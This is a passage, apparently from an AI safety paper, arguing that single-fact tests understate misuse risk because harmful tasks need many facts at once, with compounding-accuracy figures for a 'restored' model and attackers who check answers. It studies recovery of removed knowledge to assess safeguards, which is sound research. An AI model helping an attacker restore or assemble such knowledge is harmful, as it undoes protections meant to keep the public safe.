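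Open-answer tests still check one fact at a time, but a harmful task would need several at once. If a task requires ten independent facts and a restored model gives each correctly 80 percent of the time, it gets all ten right in about 11 percent of attempts, or about 35 percent if it gives each correctly 90 percent of the time. An attacker who can check and correct some of the answers would do better, so how much knowledge must be recovered for misuse depends on the attacker as well as the model.
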